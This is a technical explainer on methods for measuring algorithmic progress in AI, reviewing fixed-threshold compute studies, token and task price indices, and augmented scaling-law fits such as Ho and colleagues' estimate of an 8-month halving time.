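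The second step is slightly uncertain, because the title of the source they cite for hardware gives a 30% annual rise in performance per dollar, which is a 23% fall in cost. Using that figure instead gives adjusted factors of 3.5 and 3.6. The choice of sample matters more. When they included open models that were not on the price-performance frontier, the adjusted factors were only 0.85 and 1.9. A factor below 1 means that prices fell by less than hardware costs did. They attribute the lower factors to developers of the off-frontier models optimising for other things, such as speed.

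The residual after the two steps is broad. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that it can include distillation and better training data. It would also include any change in the profit margins of companies that host open models.

Profit margins may be especially important when a capability is new. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell about 13-fold a year on average. The decline was 75-fold a year when a model first reached that score and 4.7-fold a year two years later. One explanation they offer is that the first company to reach a score can briefly charge a premium for it. If so, an analyst who treated the early price falls as algorithmic progress would also be counting the loss of that premium.

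### Price per token and price per task

A lower price per token does not guarantee a lower price per task. If the token price halves but a model writes three times as many tokens to solve a problem, the solution costs 50% more.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, estimated both prices for text and code models. The per-token estimate combines 21,024 posted prices with a capability scale built from 4,605 benchmark scores. At constant capability, the price per token fell about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%. Prices of models that stayed on sale fell only about 7% a year. Most of the decline came from new models that were more capable than the old ones but cost about the same.

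A 40% fall is a factor of about 1.7 a year, far below the factor of 5 to 10 estimated by Gundlach and colleagues. The two studies cover different periods, and Zhu's index covers the whole market instead of the cheapest models at each capability level. The index also depends on the distances between models on the capability scale. When Zhu removed six benchmarks that showed signs of contamination, the ranking of models barely changed, but the estimated fall shrank to about 29% a year and its interval included zero.

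Zhu could not establish whether the price per completed task fell or rose. Zhu measured token counts once, in the summer of 2026, and applied them to all the earlier months. Every interval included zero, and Zhu withdrew the per-task result reported in the paper's first version. A better estimate would need token counts measured each month.

### Equal numbers in different units

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues found a halving time of 8 months. Amodei's guess of a fourfold improvement a year implies 6 months, and the threefold improvement a year in *The Price of Progress* implies about 7.5. Byrnes argues that the similarity is no evidence that any of these figures is right, because they measure different things. Ho and colleagues' figure is about training compute. Amodei's appears to combine better training algorithms with better use of hardware. The figure in *The Price of Progress* is about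 inference, and Byrnes thinks distillation explains most of it. As the largest models improve, developers can use them to train better small models, which reach scores that once required a much larger model.

Training efficiency and inference efficiency can change independently. If a new optimiser lets a developer train the same network on a third of the tokens, training takes a third of the compute and inference takes as much as before. If a developer instead builds a larger teacher each year and uses it to train a student that matches last year's student with a third of the parameters, inference compute falls by a factor of 3 each year, while total training compute may rise. An analyst would find a factor of 3 in both cases but could not use either figure to predict the other.

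*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* nevertheless concludes that the training and inference measurements agree, and pools them into one baseline rate. It acknowledges that distillation and longer training use extra training compute to reduce inference compute, and gives this as a reason raw prices fall so fast. But dividing out hardware prices doesn't remove those savings, so they remain in the inference estimate that it pools. The agreement is also weak evidence statistically, because the 90% interval for the inference estimate on GPQA Diamond runs from 1.5 to 6.8 times a year, which is consistent with any halving time for training compute between about 4 and 19 months.

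## Measuring the compute needed to reach a fixed score

The most direct way to estimate algorithmic progress is to pick a level of performance and find out how much training compute successive methods need to reach it. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a test and a threshold, usually the score of a well-known older model.
2. Collect later methods, either by training them again or by finding published training curves, which plot a model's score against the training it has had so far.
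3. For each method, record the compute used when the score first crosses the threshold.
4. Take the lowest figure to date at each point in time, and fit a straight line to the logarithm of compute against publication date.

The regression in step 4 is

log₂ C_i = a − b t_i + e_i

The rate of progress can be estimated by fitting the line log₂ C_i = a − b t_i + e_i. Here C_i is the lowest compute that any method published by date t_i needs to reach the fixed score, t_i is in years, a is the intercept, and e_i is the error. Because the logarithm is to base 2, b is the number of times the required compute halves each year. Efficiency therefore doubles every 12/b months and grows by a factor of 2^b each year.

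The same fit works on databases of published models, but choosing which models to include is a separate problem. Timed training contests also use fixed thresholds.

### Training to the level of AlexNet

This method follows the example of *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI. They took their threshold from AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the wave of interest in neural networks. AlexNet identifies the object in a photograph from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. The five best guesses of the version they trained included the correct label for 79.1% of the test images. The original AlexNet paper reported 83.0%, though testing methods varied between papers at the time.

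Hernandez and Brown reran 15 open-source networks, most of them example models distributed with the PyTorch library, and changed few of the suggested settings. They calculated compute by multiplying the operations per image by the 1.28 million images in one pass through the training data, and then by the number of passes needed to reach the threshold. They did not rerun EfficientNet-b0, the most efficient network, and instead used the number of passes its developers supplied.

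Six networks held the record at some point:

| Network | Year | Passes needed | Billion operations per image | Reduction in compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 90 | 0.77 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 8 | 2.00 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet v1 | 2017 | 11 | 0.57 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 2017 | 24 | 0.14 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 20 | 0.14 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 2019 | 4 | 0.39 | 44 |

GoogLeNet took less compute than AlexNet to reach the same score because it needed far fewer passes over the training data, even though it did more arithmetic per image. The ShuffleNets reduced compute mostly by doing less arithmetic per image.

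Fitting the regression to these six rows, with whole years as dates, gives b = 0.74 and a doubling time of 16 months, which matches the published figure. The ordinary 95% interval is about 13 to 21 months, which is probably too narrow because a record can only fall, so the errors are not independent. Using only the first and last rows gives 15 months. Moore's law, the historical trend in hardware, would have made the same training 11 times cheaper over the period.

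The paper also compares two English-to-French translation systems. The older one, Seq2Seq, took 4.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train. A transformer published three years later took 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP for its full training run, and its developers reported that it matched Seq2Seq about 20% of the way through. The efficiency gain is therefore 4.0 × 10¹⁹ / (0.20 × 3.3 × 10¹⁸), or 61, and the doubling time is about 6 months. The reliability of this rate can't be estimated from the data, because a line through only two points has no scatter around it.

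Rates of progress estimated over short intervals are especially unreliable. OpenAI Five, a system that plays the video game Dota 2, reached the same skill with a fifth of the compute when OpenAI retrained it two months later. This implies that efficiency doubled every 25 days, which would be a gain of about 25,000 times if the trend lasted a year. Hernandez and Brown caution that this result comes from one research group, and that the game kept changing during the original training.

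### Counting samples instead of operations

The resource measured in the regression can be anything that training consumes. In *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*, Dorner (2021) counted samples when applying the method to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. A sample is one frame of a game or one step of a simulation. Samples are easy to collect in a simulator but hard to collect on a real robot, which is slow and can break.

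A program that needs fewer samples may not need less compute, because it can learn from each sample many times. In an extreme case that Dorner cites, this took 32 times as much compute per sample.

Dorner read the sample counts off published training curves and did no new training. Sample efficiency doubled every 10 to 18 months on Atari video games. For simulated robots, it doubled every 5 to 24 months when the program received the robot's position directly, and every 4 to 9 months when it worked from images. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues quote the overall range as 5 to 18 months, which is narrower than Dorner's results.

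### How high to set the threshold

Much of the variation in Dorner's results comes from the threshold. Each row below uses one task and two scores.

| Task | Lower threshold | Doubling time (months) | Higher threshold | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (one-legged robot) | 1,000 | 24.0 | 3,000 | 8.0 |
| Ant (four-legged robot) | 1,000 | 16.4 | 3,000 | 11.6 |
| Cheetah Run (from images) | 400 | 3.7 | 800 | 9.2 |
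| 57 Atari games | Score of DQN (2015) | 10.8 | Score of C51 (2017) | 17.8 |

On Hopper, measured progress is a factor of 1.4 a year at one threshold and 2.8 at the other. Raising the threshold increases the measured rate on the first two tasks and lowers it on the last two, so there is no general correction. Analysts can only try several thresholds and report the result for each.

Hernandez and Brown also tried a threshold of 92.9%, the level of ResNet-50, a 2015 network. They found that the compute needed fell tenfold over four years and reported a doubling time of 17 months, although a tenfold fall in four years implies about 14 months. The reported figure is close to the 16 months at the AlexNet level. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* still criticises the approach as sensitive to the exact benchmark and threshold.

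A high threshold also leaves fewer crossings to fit, so the estimate can depend heavily on the fitting rule. At C51's score, the record had changed only once in three years. Dorner's main rule adds a point for every publication, carrying the best result forward if the new one is no better, and gives 17.8 months. Using only the publications that set a record gives 1.2 months, because it ignores the long period without a new record. Treating the record as a continuous line up to August 2020 gives 42.6 months. At DQN's lower score, where the record changed more often, the same rules give 10.8, 8.2 and 12.2 months.

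### Tuning and training curves

Developers usually tune a model for its final score rather than for reaching an older model's score quickly. They often cut the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the parameters, in sudden steps during training. Many of the newer image networks crossed the AlexNet threshold at exactly pass 31, just after the first cut. When Hernandez and Brown replaced the steps with a smooth decline, measured efficiency often rose by a factor of 2 to 4, while final accuracy barely changed.

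"Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks" kept AlexNet's original training schedule. If smoothing accounted for a factor of 2 to 4 of ShuffleNet v2's 25-fold gain, the doubling time for efficiency up to 2018 would lengthen from about 16 months to between 20 and 27 months.

The older model can also look less efficient than it was. Training curves flatten towards the end, and setting the threshold at the old model's final score includes all the compute used on that flat stretch. AlexNet reached 78.8% after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, then used nearly a third of its compute to gain the last 0.3 percentage points. Had its developers stopped after 62 passes, the 44-fold gain would have been 30-fold.

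Retuning an old method can look like a new discovery. Researchers made Rainbow, a 2017 program for playing Atari games, more than ten times as sample-efficient on a group of games by later adjusting its settings for short training runs. Dorner attributes this gain to renewed interest in learning from few samples rather than to conceptual progress.

Reading the crossing point off a curve adds further error. If a plot shows a score of 1,800 at one million frames and 2,200 at two million, linear interpolation puts the crossing of 2,000 at 1.5 million. Scores also fluctuate, so a program may first cross the target by luck, before it can reliably score that well. Infrequent measurements add the most relative error when a program learns quickly. EfficientNet-b0 needed four passes, but if its developers checked accuracy only once per pass, it could have crossed the target at any point between the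 end of the third pass and the end of the fourth, which would put the gain between 44-fold and 59-fold.

### Methods that never reach the threshold

Some training runs end below the threshold, so the analyst knows only that the method needs more compute than the run used. Statisticians call this a censored observation. Leaving out such a run doesn't affect a fit of the records if it used more compute than the current record, because it can't have set a new one. A run that used less might have set a record had it continued.

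Censoring biases the estimate more when the regression includes every method instead of only the record-setting ones. Early methods are more likely to fall short of the score, so dropping the failures removes the methods that need the most compute from the early years and makes progress look slower. A Tobit regression keeps them. For each method that reaches the score, it uses the observed compute, and for each method that stops short at budget B, it uses the probability that the required compute exceeds B. This assumes that every method would reach the score with enough compute, but some training curves level off below it.

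When a program reaches its compute limit before reaching the target score, recording the limit as the compute it needed can understate progress. Hernandez and Brown describe a benchmark of 1,892 optimisation problems on which commercial software became twice as fast every 13 months over 21 years. Any program that failed to solve a problem within 30,000 seconds was given a time of 30,000 seconds. If an early program would have needed 300,000 seconds and a later one takes 300, the recorded gain is 100-fold instead of 1,000-fold.

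Observations can also be censored at the low end. Dorner excluded some results because the published plot was too coarse near the start or because its axis cut off the relevant scores. Several of these results might have set records, so excluding them could leave out some of the fastest learners.

The method also excludes the progress that made the threshold attainable. AlexNet reached a level that no earlier system had reached, but the 44-fold figure omits its gain over those systems. Hernandez and Brown think such gains could be 100-fold or more and therefore regard their estimate as too low. They did not measure these gains, and doing so would require extrapolating the older systems' performance far beyond their training runs.

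### Why old thresholds become uninformative

A later method may be designed for performance far above the threshold. VGG-11, a 2014 network, looks like a step backwards at AlexNet's accuracy because it needed 1.4 times as much compute to get there, though it eventually scored 86.8%. ResNet-50 was also larger than the task required, and a scaled-down version reached the threshold with less than half the compute. The mismatch is much greater for current systems, and techniques that help only in large models may show no benefit at all.

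Researchers also lose interest in old targets. Dorner found no improvement in 2020 on the full set of Atari games, but researchers had shifted their focus from the median score to the hardest games. The result is therefore weak evidence that algorithms had stopped improving.

When a threshold is very easy, the number of samples needed to reach it eventually can't fall much further. On Walker Walk, a simulated walking task, a program would learn to walk from a single sample within six and a half years if the trend continued. Dorner considers this most likely impossible, so the exponential trend has to end. Moving the threshold closer to current performance avoids this problem but leaves only a few years of data.

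### Fixing compute and measuring the score

The mirror procedure compares old and new models trained with the same compute. Every model has a score at the chosen budget, so none drops out for missing a threshold. The logit conversion, with Δ as the rise in logits and s as the logits gained from tenfold compute, then gives an annual factor over y years of

g = 10^(Δ/(s y))

Dorner prefers fixed scores because it is unclear what a doubled score means. With training limited to 200 million frames, the best median Atari score doubled every 23 months, but comparing this with a doubling time for efficiency requires an estimate of s.

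The gain measured at the old method's score equals the gain measured at the new method's score only if the old and new curves are parallel.

Epoch AI's fixed-compute comparison of gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3 assumes that the two models used similar amounts of training compute, which is easy to check. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters (N) and trained on 300 billion tokens (D), so 6ND gives about 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP. The model card for OpenAI's *gpt-oss* reports that training a larger sister model took 2.1 million H100-hours and that the 20b model needed almost ten times less. An H100 does about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At an assumed 40% utilisation, 210,000 hours comes to 3.0 × 10²³ FLOP. Utilisation of 30% or 50% would give 2.3 or 3.8 × 10²³.

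The models came out about 5.2 years apart, so the published estimate of 2 to 5 times a year implies a total gain of 37 to 4,300 times. This range depends on the slope of score against compute. For illustrative MMLU scores of 45% and 85%, which are 1.94 logits apart, a slope of 1.24 logits per tenfold increase in compute gives a factor of 2 a year, and a slope of 0.53 gives 5. Errors in the compute figures matter much less. If gpt-oss-20b used twice the assumed compute, the annual factor would fall by only about 12%.

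The comparison may overstate progress in training methods, because gpt-oss-20b reasons at length before answering and so uses extra compute at inference.

The slope may cause an error in the opposite direction. The GPT models used to estimate it were released over several years, so their scores probably rose because of better methods as well as more compute. In that case, s is too high and the estimated gain is too low. If compute accounted for only two-thirds of the slope, an estimated gain of 3 times a year would become 5.2 times.

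## Fitting a scaling law with a time term

To estimate progress with an augmented scaling law, the analyst adds publication date to the scaling law, fits the formula to models from many years, and calculates how quickly the resources needed for a given loss have fallen. This method can use every model with a known loss, size, dataset and publication date, whereas a fixed-threshold estimate uses only the models that reach one chosen score.

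Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu applied this approach to image recognition in 2022 and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 9 months. Ho and colleagues applied it to language models in a March 2024 preprint and revised the paper for NeurIPS later that year. The two versions give somewhat different numbers.

### From the scaling law to a doubling time

The derivation starts from the ordinary scaling law. The exponents now have longer names, to keep them apart from the coefficients on time:

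L = E + A/N^α_param + B/D^β_data

Let t be the number of years since a reference date. Better methods make each parameter and each token more useful, as if the model had more of both. Ho and colleagues assume that this advantage grows exponentially:

N_eff = N e^(at) and D_eff = D e^(bt)

N_eff is the effective number of parameters and D_eff the effective amount of data. The constants a and b are their annual growth rates. Putting N_eff in place of N turns the parameter penalty into

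A/(N e^(at))^α_param = (A/N^α_param) e^(−α_param a t)

Time is multiplied by the product of α_param and a, which the paper calls α_year. In the same way, β_year is the product of β_data and b. The augmented scaling law is therefore

L = E + (A/N^α_param) e^(−α_year t) + (B/D^β_data) e^(−β_year t)

At t = 0 the formula reduces to the ordinary scaling law, which is a quick check that the exponents are in the right places. It can use either N_eff or the separate time factor, but using both would count the progress twice.

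Effective parameters double when e^(at) = 2. Since a = α_year/α_param, the doubling time is

T_N = (α_param/α_year) ln 2

and the doubling time for effective data is

T_D = (β_data/β_year) ln 2

Effective compute is 6 N_eff D_eff, or 6ND e^((a+b)t), so the two growth rates add:

1/T_C = 1/T_N + 1/T_D

Suppose, for illustration, that α_param is 0.08, β_data is 0.04, and both time coefficients are 0.0277 a year, so each penalty shrinks by about 2.7% a year. Then T_N is 24 months, T_D is 12 months, and T_C is 1/(1/24 + 1/12), or 8 months. T_D is shorter than T_N because the loss responds less to data than to parameters. A developer would need twice the tokens to cut the data penalty by 2.7%, but only 41% more parameters to cut the parameter penalty by the same percentage. After two years, a model with half the parameters and a quarter of the tokens reaches the original loss with an eighth of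 the compute.

### The models in the dataset

Ho and colleagues collected over 400 language models published between 2012 and 2023. Most of the losses came from about 200 papers, and the researchers tested 25 models themselves. About 231 models had all the information required for the formula. The tests were WikiText-103 and WikiText-2, which consist of Wikipedia articles and share a test set, and Penn Treebank, an older collection of mostly newspaper text.

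They left out distilled and compressed models, models that look up text while running, and models designed by automated search, because these may scale differently. They also kept at most three models from any paper, since models from one paper tend to share strengths and errors. This removed roughly another 35 or 50 models (the paper gives both figures).

Ho and colleagues checked whether the models had trained on the benchmarks. About 85% had trained on a benchmark's training text but not its test text, about 2% on neither, and the rest on both. A fit to the first group alone gave a doubling time of 5.7 months, close to the 6.1 months from the full revised dataset.

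Changes in testing could also look like algorithmic progress. In one experiment the paper cites, switching an older kind of network from whole words to fragments of words cut perplexity by about 30%. Algorithmic progress is estimated to lower perplexity by about 10% a year, so the switch alone had as much effect as more than three years of progress. Spread over the eleven years of data, however, it comes to only about 3% a year, which could not explain most of the trend. Longer context may matter more. The paper roughly calculates that it reduced loss each year by 10% to 60% as much as algorithmic progress did, but does not adjust for it.

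A less obvious problem is that the preferred fit defines D as the size of the training dataset, not the number of tokens processed. Some of the papers report between 100 and 1,000 passes through the same text, and for those models 6ND greatly understates the training compute. Ho and colleagues point out that a model learns less from each repeated pass. But a second pass takes as many FLOP as the first, so the estimated rate doesn't apply to compute unless the amount of repetition stayed about the same over the years.

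Counting every token processed, and using only models with a known number of passes, reduced the estimated doubling time to 3.0 months, with a 95% interval of 0.9 to 22. Keeping the other models and assuming one pass for each reduced it to 1.7 months, with an interval that included negative values, meaning that efficiency could have declined. How much this choice matters can't be determined from the data, because about 100 models have no reported number of passes.

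### Choosing a specification

A specification is one version of the formula and the settings used to fit it. Ho and colleagues compared 15 versions, each with six strengths of regularisation, or 90 specifications in total. Regularisation penalises large coefficients, which makes the fit less likely to follow noise in the data.

They compared specifications by leave-one-out cross-validation:

1. Remove one language model from the dataset.
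2. Fit the formula to the rest.
3. Predict the loss of the removed model and square the error.
4. Repeat for every model and average the squared errors.

Their preferred formula has separate values of A and B for each benchmark, but the same exponents and rates of progress for all three. Its average squared error in the preprint was 0.0486, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.22 in loss, or 25% in perplexity.

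A formula with a separate rate of progress for each benchmark did slightly better, with an error of 0.0485. The researchers chose the formula with a single rate partly because it is easier to interpret. The gap was wider in the revised paper, where the error was about 0.042 with separate rates and 0.048 with a single rate.

Replacing N and D with total compute would simplify the formula further, but it would treat a one-parameter model trained on 10²⁴ tokens as equal to a model with 10¹² parameters trained on 10¹² tokens. Real models also divide their compute differently, and the ratio of tokens to parameters in the dataset varies by more than five orders of magnitude. The compute-only fit gave implausibly short doubling times of 1 to 5 months. Its squared error was about 15 times that of the preferred formula in the preprint but only about a fifth higher in the revised paper, so the case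 against it now depends mostly on its unrealistic assumptions.

### Setting the irreducible loss to zero

Ho and colleagues set E, the loss floor, to zero in nearly all their formulas because the data gave poor estimates of it. This changes the meaning of the exponents, because without a floor the fitted curve can flatten only if they are small. The fitted exponents were 0.068 for parameters and 0.040 for data, compared with 0.348 and 0.366 in the corrected Chinchilla fit.

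The doubling times are less sensitive to this choice than the exponents. Leaving out E shrinks the exponents and the time coefficients by similar proportions, so most of the error cancels in their ratio. In the preprint, estimating E along with the other parameters changed the doubling time only from 8.4 to 8.8 months.

That check is weaker than it looks, because the fit put E at about zero anyway. The revised paper's estimate for WikiText-2 was slightly negative, which is impossible for an average loss. The corrected Chinchilla fit, on different text, has an E of 1.817. The researchers warn against using their constants to decide how to scale a model.

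### The estimated rate

Ho and colleagues calculated uncertainty by bootstrapping. They drew a random sample of models from the dataset, allowing repeats, refitted the formula, and did this 100 times. The spread of the results gives the interval. With only 100 samples, each end of a 95% interval depends on two or three refits.

| Fit | Preprint: months to double (95% interval) | Revised paper: months to double (90% interval) |
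|---|---|---|
| Preferred formula | 8.4 (4.5 to 14.3) | 6.1 (3.3 to 11.3) |
| Several specifications combined | 7.8 (1.5 to 17.6) | 7.5 (1.7 to 22.5) |
| Irreducible loss estimated | 8.8 (4.2 to 18.7) | 5.4 (2.4 to 10.8) |
| Adjustment for vocabulary size | 8.0 (4.0 to 17.1) | 5.5 (2.6 to 11.8) |
| Correlated errors within each paper | 8.1 (2.9 to 13.8) | 4.5 (1.5 to 9.9) |

The fit in the last row keeps all the models from each paper and estimates a correlation of about 0.45 between the errors of models from the same paper.

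In the preprint, the time coefficients were 0.004 for parameters and 0.036 for data, and the corresponding exponents were 0.068 and 0.040. The formula gives a T_N of about 141 months and a T_D of about 9.2 months, so T_C is 8.7 months. This differs slightly from the published headline figure of 8.4 months because of rounding and the use of a bootstrap median. Almost all the measured progress is in data efficiency, but the division between data and parameters is very unstable.

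The researchers also calculated the doubling time numerically. They worked out how much loss would fall if compute doubled and was split optimally between parameters and tokens, then how long algorithmic progress would take to reduce loss by the same amount. This gave 8.6 months in the preprint and 6.1 months in the revised paper. Both methods use the same fitted constants and should agree closely, so the numerical result confirms the algebra but adds no evidence about the true rate.

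To find out whether progress had sped up, the researchers let the rate change at the start of a given year, and tried each year from 2016 to 2020. Progress was faster after the cutoff in every case, but the difference was large only for 2017. One large difference in five attempts is weak evidence of a speedup, and the researchers say they could not have detected a modest one with their data.

### Corrections to the estimate

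Two changes explain most of the difference between the versions. Ho and colleagues rechecked the data and fixed errors, which lowered the preferred estimate from 8.4 to 6.1 months. They also combined specifications differently. The preprint used the ten that predicted best, so one formula could appear several times with different regularisation strengths. The revised paper used each formula once, at its best regularisation strength, which gave more weight to disagreement between formulas and widened the interval.

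Parker Whitfill also found a bug in the code. Epoch AI reports that the bug did not change the numbers much, and now gives the result as a factor of 3 per year, with an interval of 1.5 to 64.

These figures match the revised abstract, in which Ho and colleagues give a halving time of about 8 months, with a 90% interval of around 2 to 22 months. A halving time of 22 months is a factor of 1.5 a year, and one of 2 months is a factor of 64. Epoch AI calls the range a 95% interval, but the 90% label is probably right, because a footnote in the paper gives a wider range of 0.9 to 24.6 months for the same estimate.

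The upper limit of 64 is very sensitive to rounding. The unrounded lower limit on the halving time is 1.7 months, which gives a factor of about 133 a year. Ho and colleagues are sceptical of such short halving times and say they included them for transparency.

### The gain from the transformer

Ho and colleagues also estimated how much of the progress came from the transformer, which researchers introduced in 2017. Their data had 103 transformers and 127 other models, mostly recurrent networks, an older design that reads text one token at a time. They added a constant that multiplies the whole predicted loss when the model is a transformer. (The published equation has α_year as the exponent on effective parameters, which must be a misprint for α_param.)

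In the preprint, the transformer lowered loss by 4.6%, and its compute-equivalent gain was 7.2, with a 95% interval of 3.3 to 45.7. The revised paper reports a gain of 9.6, with a 90% interval of 4.3 to 34.5. Both gains are for a compute budget of 10²⁵ FLOP. At 10²² FLOP, they are 6.6 and 8.4.

A 4.6% difference in loss corresponds to a large gain in compute because the fitted curve is so flat. The preprint's exponents give an exponent of loss on compute, γ, of about 0.025. An old design would therefore need 0.954^(−1/0.025), or about 6.6 times, the compute to lower its loss by 4.6%. If γ were 0.05, it would need only 2.6 times the compute. The paper describes its curve as having an exponent of roughly 0.05, but its constants imply about half that.

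A gain of 7.2 equals nearly two years of progress at the preprint's overall rate. The gain could be larger on long texts, because transformers use distant context better than recurrent networks do.

The researchers also tried to estimate the rate among non-transformers alone. In the preprint, the doubling time was 8.8 months, but the interval ran from −30.6 to 34.8 months. Such an interval is hard to interpret because the doubling time rises to infinity as progress slows to zero, and becomes negative when efficiency declines. An interval for the annual growth rate, a + b, avoids this problem.

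### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes that efficiency depends only on the date, which Whitfill disputes. It also models the change over time as a smooth trend, so the fit spreads the effect of a sudden advance over the surrounding years. The method is poorly suited to measuring progress over a year or two, or the effect of one innovation.

The formula also assumes that different architectures follow the same kind of scaling law. Hoffmann and colleagues derived the law from transformers, but more than half the models in this dataset use other designs. If transformers gain more from scale than recurrent networks, a formula with shared exponents may attribute some of that advantage to the date, because the transformers in the data are newer and often larger. Ho and colleagues reply that recurrent networks also improve predictably with scale, and that many versions of the formula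 gave similar rates of progress.

Finally, the formula assumes that a method that doubles efficiency for a small model also doubles it for a large one. The revised paper gives a counterexample. Switching from Kaplan and colleagues' recommended split of compute between parameters and data to the Chinchilla paper's split reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.25 at the scale of GPT-2, and by 1.6 at the scale of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. (The preprint gave 1.75 and 4.) The fitted rate should mostly exclude this saving, because the formula takes each model's parameters and data as given and measures only how well the model used them.

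### Constant or changing exponents

Algorithmic progress could also change the exponents. If they grow over time, the curve of loss against compute becomes steeper, and larger models gain more from newer methods.

Ho and colleagues tested three formulas that allow for different exponents:

- One gives transformers and other models different exponents, and keeps the usual time terms.
- One removes the time terms and lets the exponents change with the date.
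- One keeps the time terms and also lets the exponents change.

Here are the lowest squared errors that each formula achieved at any regularisation strength.

| Formula | Preprint | Revised paper |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred formula, constant exponents | 0.0486 | 0.0468 |
| Different exponents for transformers | 0.0501 | 0.0438 |
| Changing exponents, no time terms | 0.0630 | 0.0514 |
| Changing exponents and time terms | 0.0486 | 0.0461 |
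| No algorithmic progress | 0.0631 | 0.0629 |

Both versions of the paper state that the preferred formula outperformed the alternatives. In the preprint, it outperformed the formula with both kinds of progress by less than 0.0001. In the revised results, that formula and the one with separate exponents for transformers both outperformed the preferred formula.

These differences are too small to decide the matter. If the errors were independent and normally distributed, an average squared error of 0.0486 from 231 models would have a standard error of about 0.0045. A comparison on the same models is more precise than this standard error suggests, but a difference of 0.0001 is still negligible.

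The formulas are hard to tell apart because they make similar predictions for the models in the data. Suppose a year of progress cuts the parameter penalty by 3% for every model if the exponents are constant, but by 1% for each tenfold increase in size above the smallest model if they change. Both formulas then give a 3% cut for a model 1,000 times larger than the smallest. For a model a million times larger, the cut is still 3% with constant exponents but about 6% with changing ones. An analyst could distinguish the formulas using large and small models from both early and late years, but there were no very large language models in the early years.

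Ho and colleagues give two more reasons to think that changes in the exponents were unimportant. When they allowed progress through both the exponents and the ordinary time terms, most of it came through the time terms. The formula that relied on changing exponents alone predicted about as badly as one with no progress.

The second reason may reflect the form of the formula, which makes each exponent change in proportion to log Y, where Y is the year. If Y is the calendar year, log Y rises by only 0.0055 between 2012 and 2023, so the exponents can barely change unless the coefficient on log Y is large. Regularisation discourages large coefficients, and the fitted ones were only about 0.001 to 0.01. In the revised results, removing regularisation cut this formula's error from about 0.063 to 0.051, which fits that explanation, though the preprint shows no such improvement. Measuring time in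 years since the start of the data would give a fairer test.

### Why 22,000-fold is an extrapolation

The total gain of about 22,000-fold comes from assuming a constant halving time of 8 months from 2014 to 2023. Ho and colleagues say that no comparison in their data shows even a 10,000-fold gain.

Observing such a gain directly would require an old model that used 22,000 times more compute than a new model with the same loss. About 80% of the models with known compute lie between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP, which differ by a factor of 25,000. The old model would have to be near the top of that range and the new one near the bottom, but researchers in 2014 did not train models with anywhere near that much compute.

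The reductions they could observe were much smaller. They picked well-known models from recent years and found later ones that reached a similar loss with 5 to 100 times less compute. The paper gives these savings as "per year", but they must be totals, since it also gives halving times of 6 to 15 months. In the preprint, the halving time was 14.9 months at the level of Megatron-LM, a 2019 model from Nvidia, and 5.9 months at the level of GPT-2. The revised paper gives 11.7 months for Megatron-LM and 16.6 for a later model, ALiBi. Both are longer than the 6.1 months from its preferred formula.

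Extrapolation also magnifies the uncertainty in the rate. Over 9.6 years, the preprint's interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months implies a total gain between about 270-fold and 51 million-fold. The revised preferred estimate of 6.1 months implies a gain of about 480,000-fold, while the slow end of the revised combined interval, 22.5 months, implies only 35-fold.

A single total also doesn't show whether progress depends on scale, which *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* investigates with training experiments. Some recent methods may barely improve models as small as those of 2014, and some older designs work better than transformers at small scale. Ho and colleagues therefore say their results are not compelling evidence that modern methods could make an extremely small model match a much larger one.

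## Telling compute-augmenting from data-augmenting progress

A better training method can save compute, data or both. Compute-augmenting progress has the same effect on performance as more compute, and data-augmenting progress has the same effect as more training data. In a formula that uses the number of parameters in place of compute, compute-augmenting progress becomes parameter-augmenting progress. In the augmented scaling law, parameter-augmenting progress is measured by a, the growth rate of effective parameters, and data-augmenting progress by b, the growth rate of effective data.

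The distinction matters most to a developer who is short of either compute or data. With a fixed stock of text, even an infinitely large network can't bring the loss below E + B/D^β, and only data-augmenting progress lowers that limit. The best-known estimates suggest that progress has been mostly compute-augmenting in image recognition but mostly data-augmenting in language models.

### The estimate for image recognition

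In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) fitted a formula to published ImageNet results, extending an earlier collection of models (124, according to the paper). They estimated training compute mostly from each network's design, dataset size and number of passes through the data. They excluded later reruns of old networks because these can benefit from newer software libraries.

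Performance, P, is the share of test images for which the network's first guess is correct. Leaving out the error term, the formula is

P = σ(X) × σ(Z)

X = α₁ + α_year t + α_compute ln(C/C₀)

Z = β₁ + β_year t + β_data ln(D/D₀)

Here σ is the S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1, t is the number of years since 2012, C is training compute and D is the number of images in the training set. C₀ and D₀ are AlexNet's values, 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP and 1.28 million images. Because the two factors multiply, each puts a ceiling on accuracy. With AlexNet's images and the methods of 2012, σ(Z) is 0.86, so no amount of compute would raise the predicted accuracy above 86%.

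| Coefficient | Estimate | Bootstrap interval |
|---|---|---|
| α_year (time, compute term) | 0.159 | 0.028 to 0.212 |
| α_compute | 0.154 | 0.075 to 0.229 |
| β_year (time, data term) | 0.019 | −0.036 to 0.089 |
| β_data | 0.063 | 0.038 to 0.089 |

(The paper calls these 95% intervals in one place and 90% intervals in another.)

Dividing α_year by α_compute gives the growth rate of effective compute, published as 1.01 a year with a 95% interval of 0.25 to 2.15. The paper reports this as 101% a year, but the rate is continuous, so effective compute grows by a factor of 2.7 a year rather than 2. The equivalent rate for data is 0.38, a factor of about 1.5 a year, with an interval of −0.47 to 1.34. The doubling time of effective compute, averaged over the bootstrap samples, is 8.95 months, with a 95% interval of 3.55 to 25.4. The paper rounds this to nine months in its headline figure.

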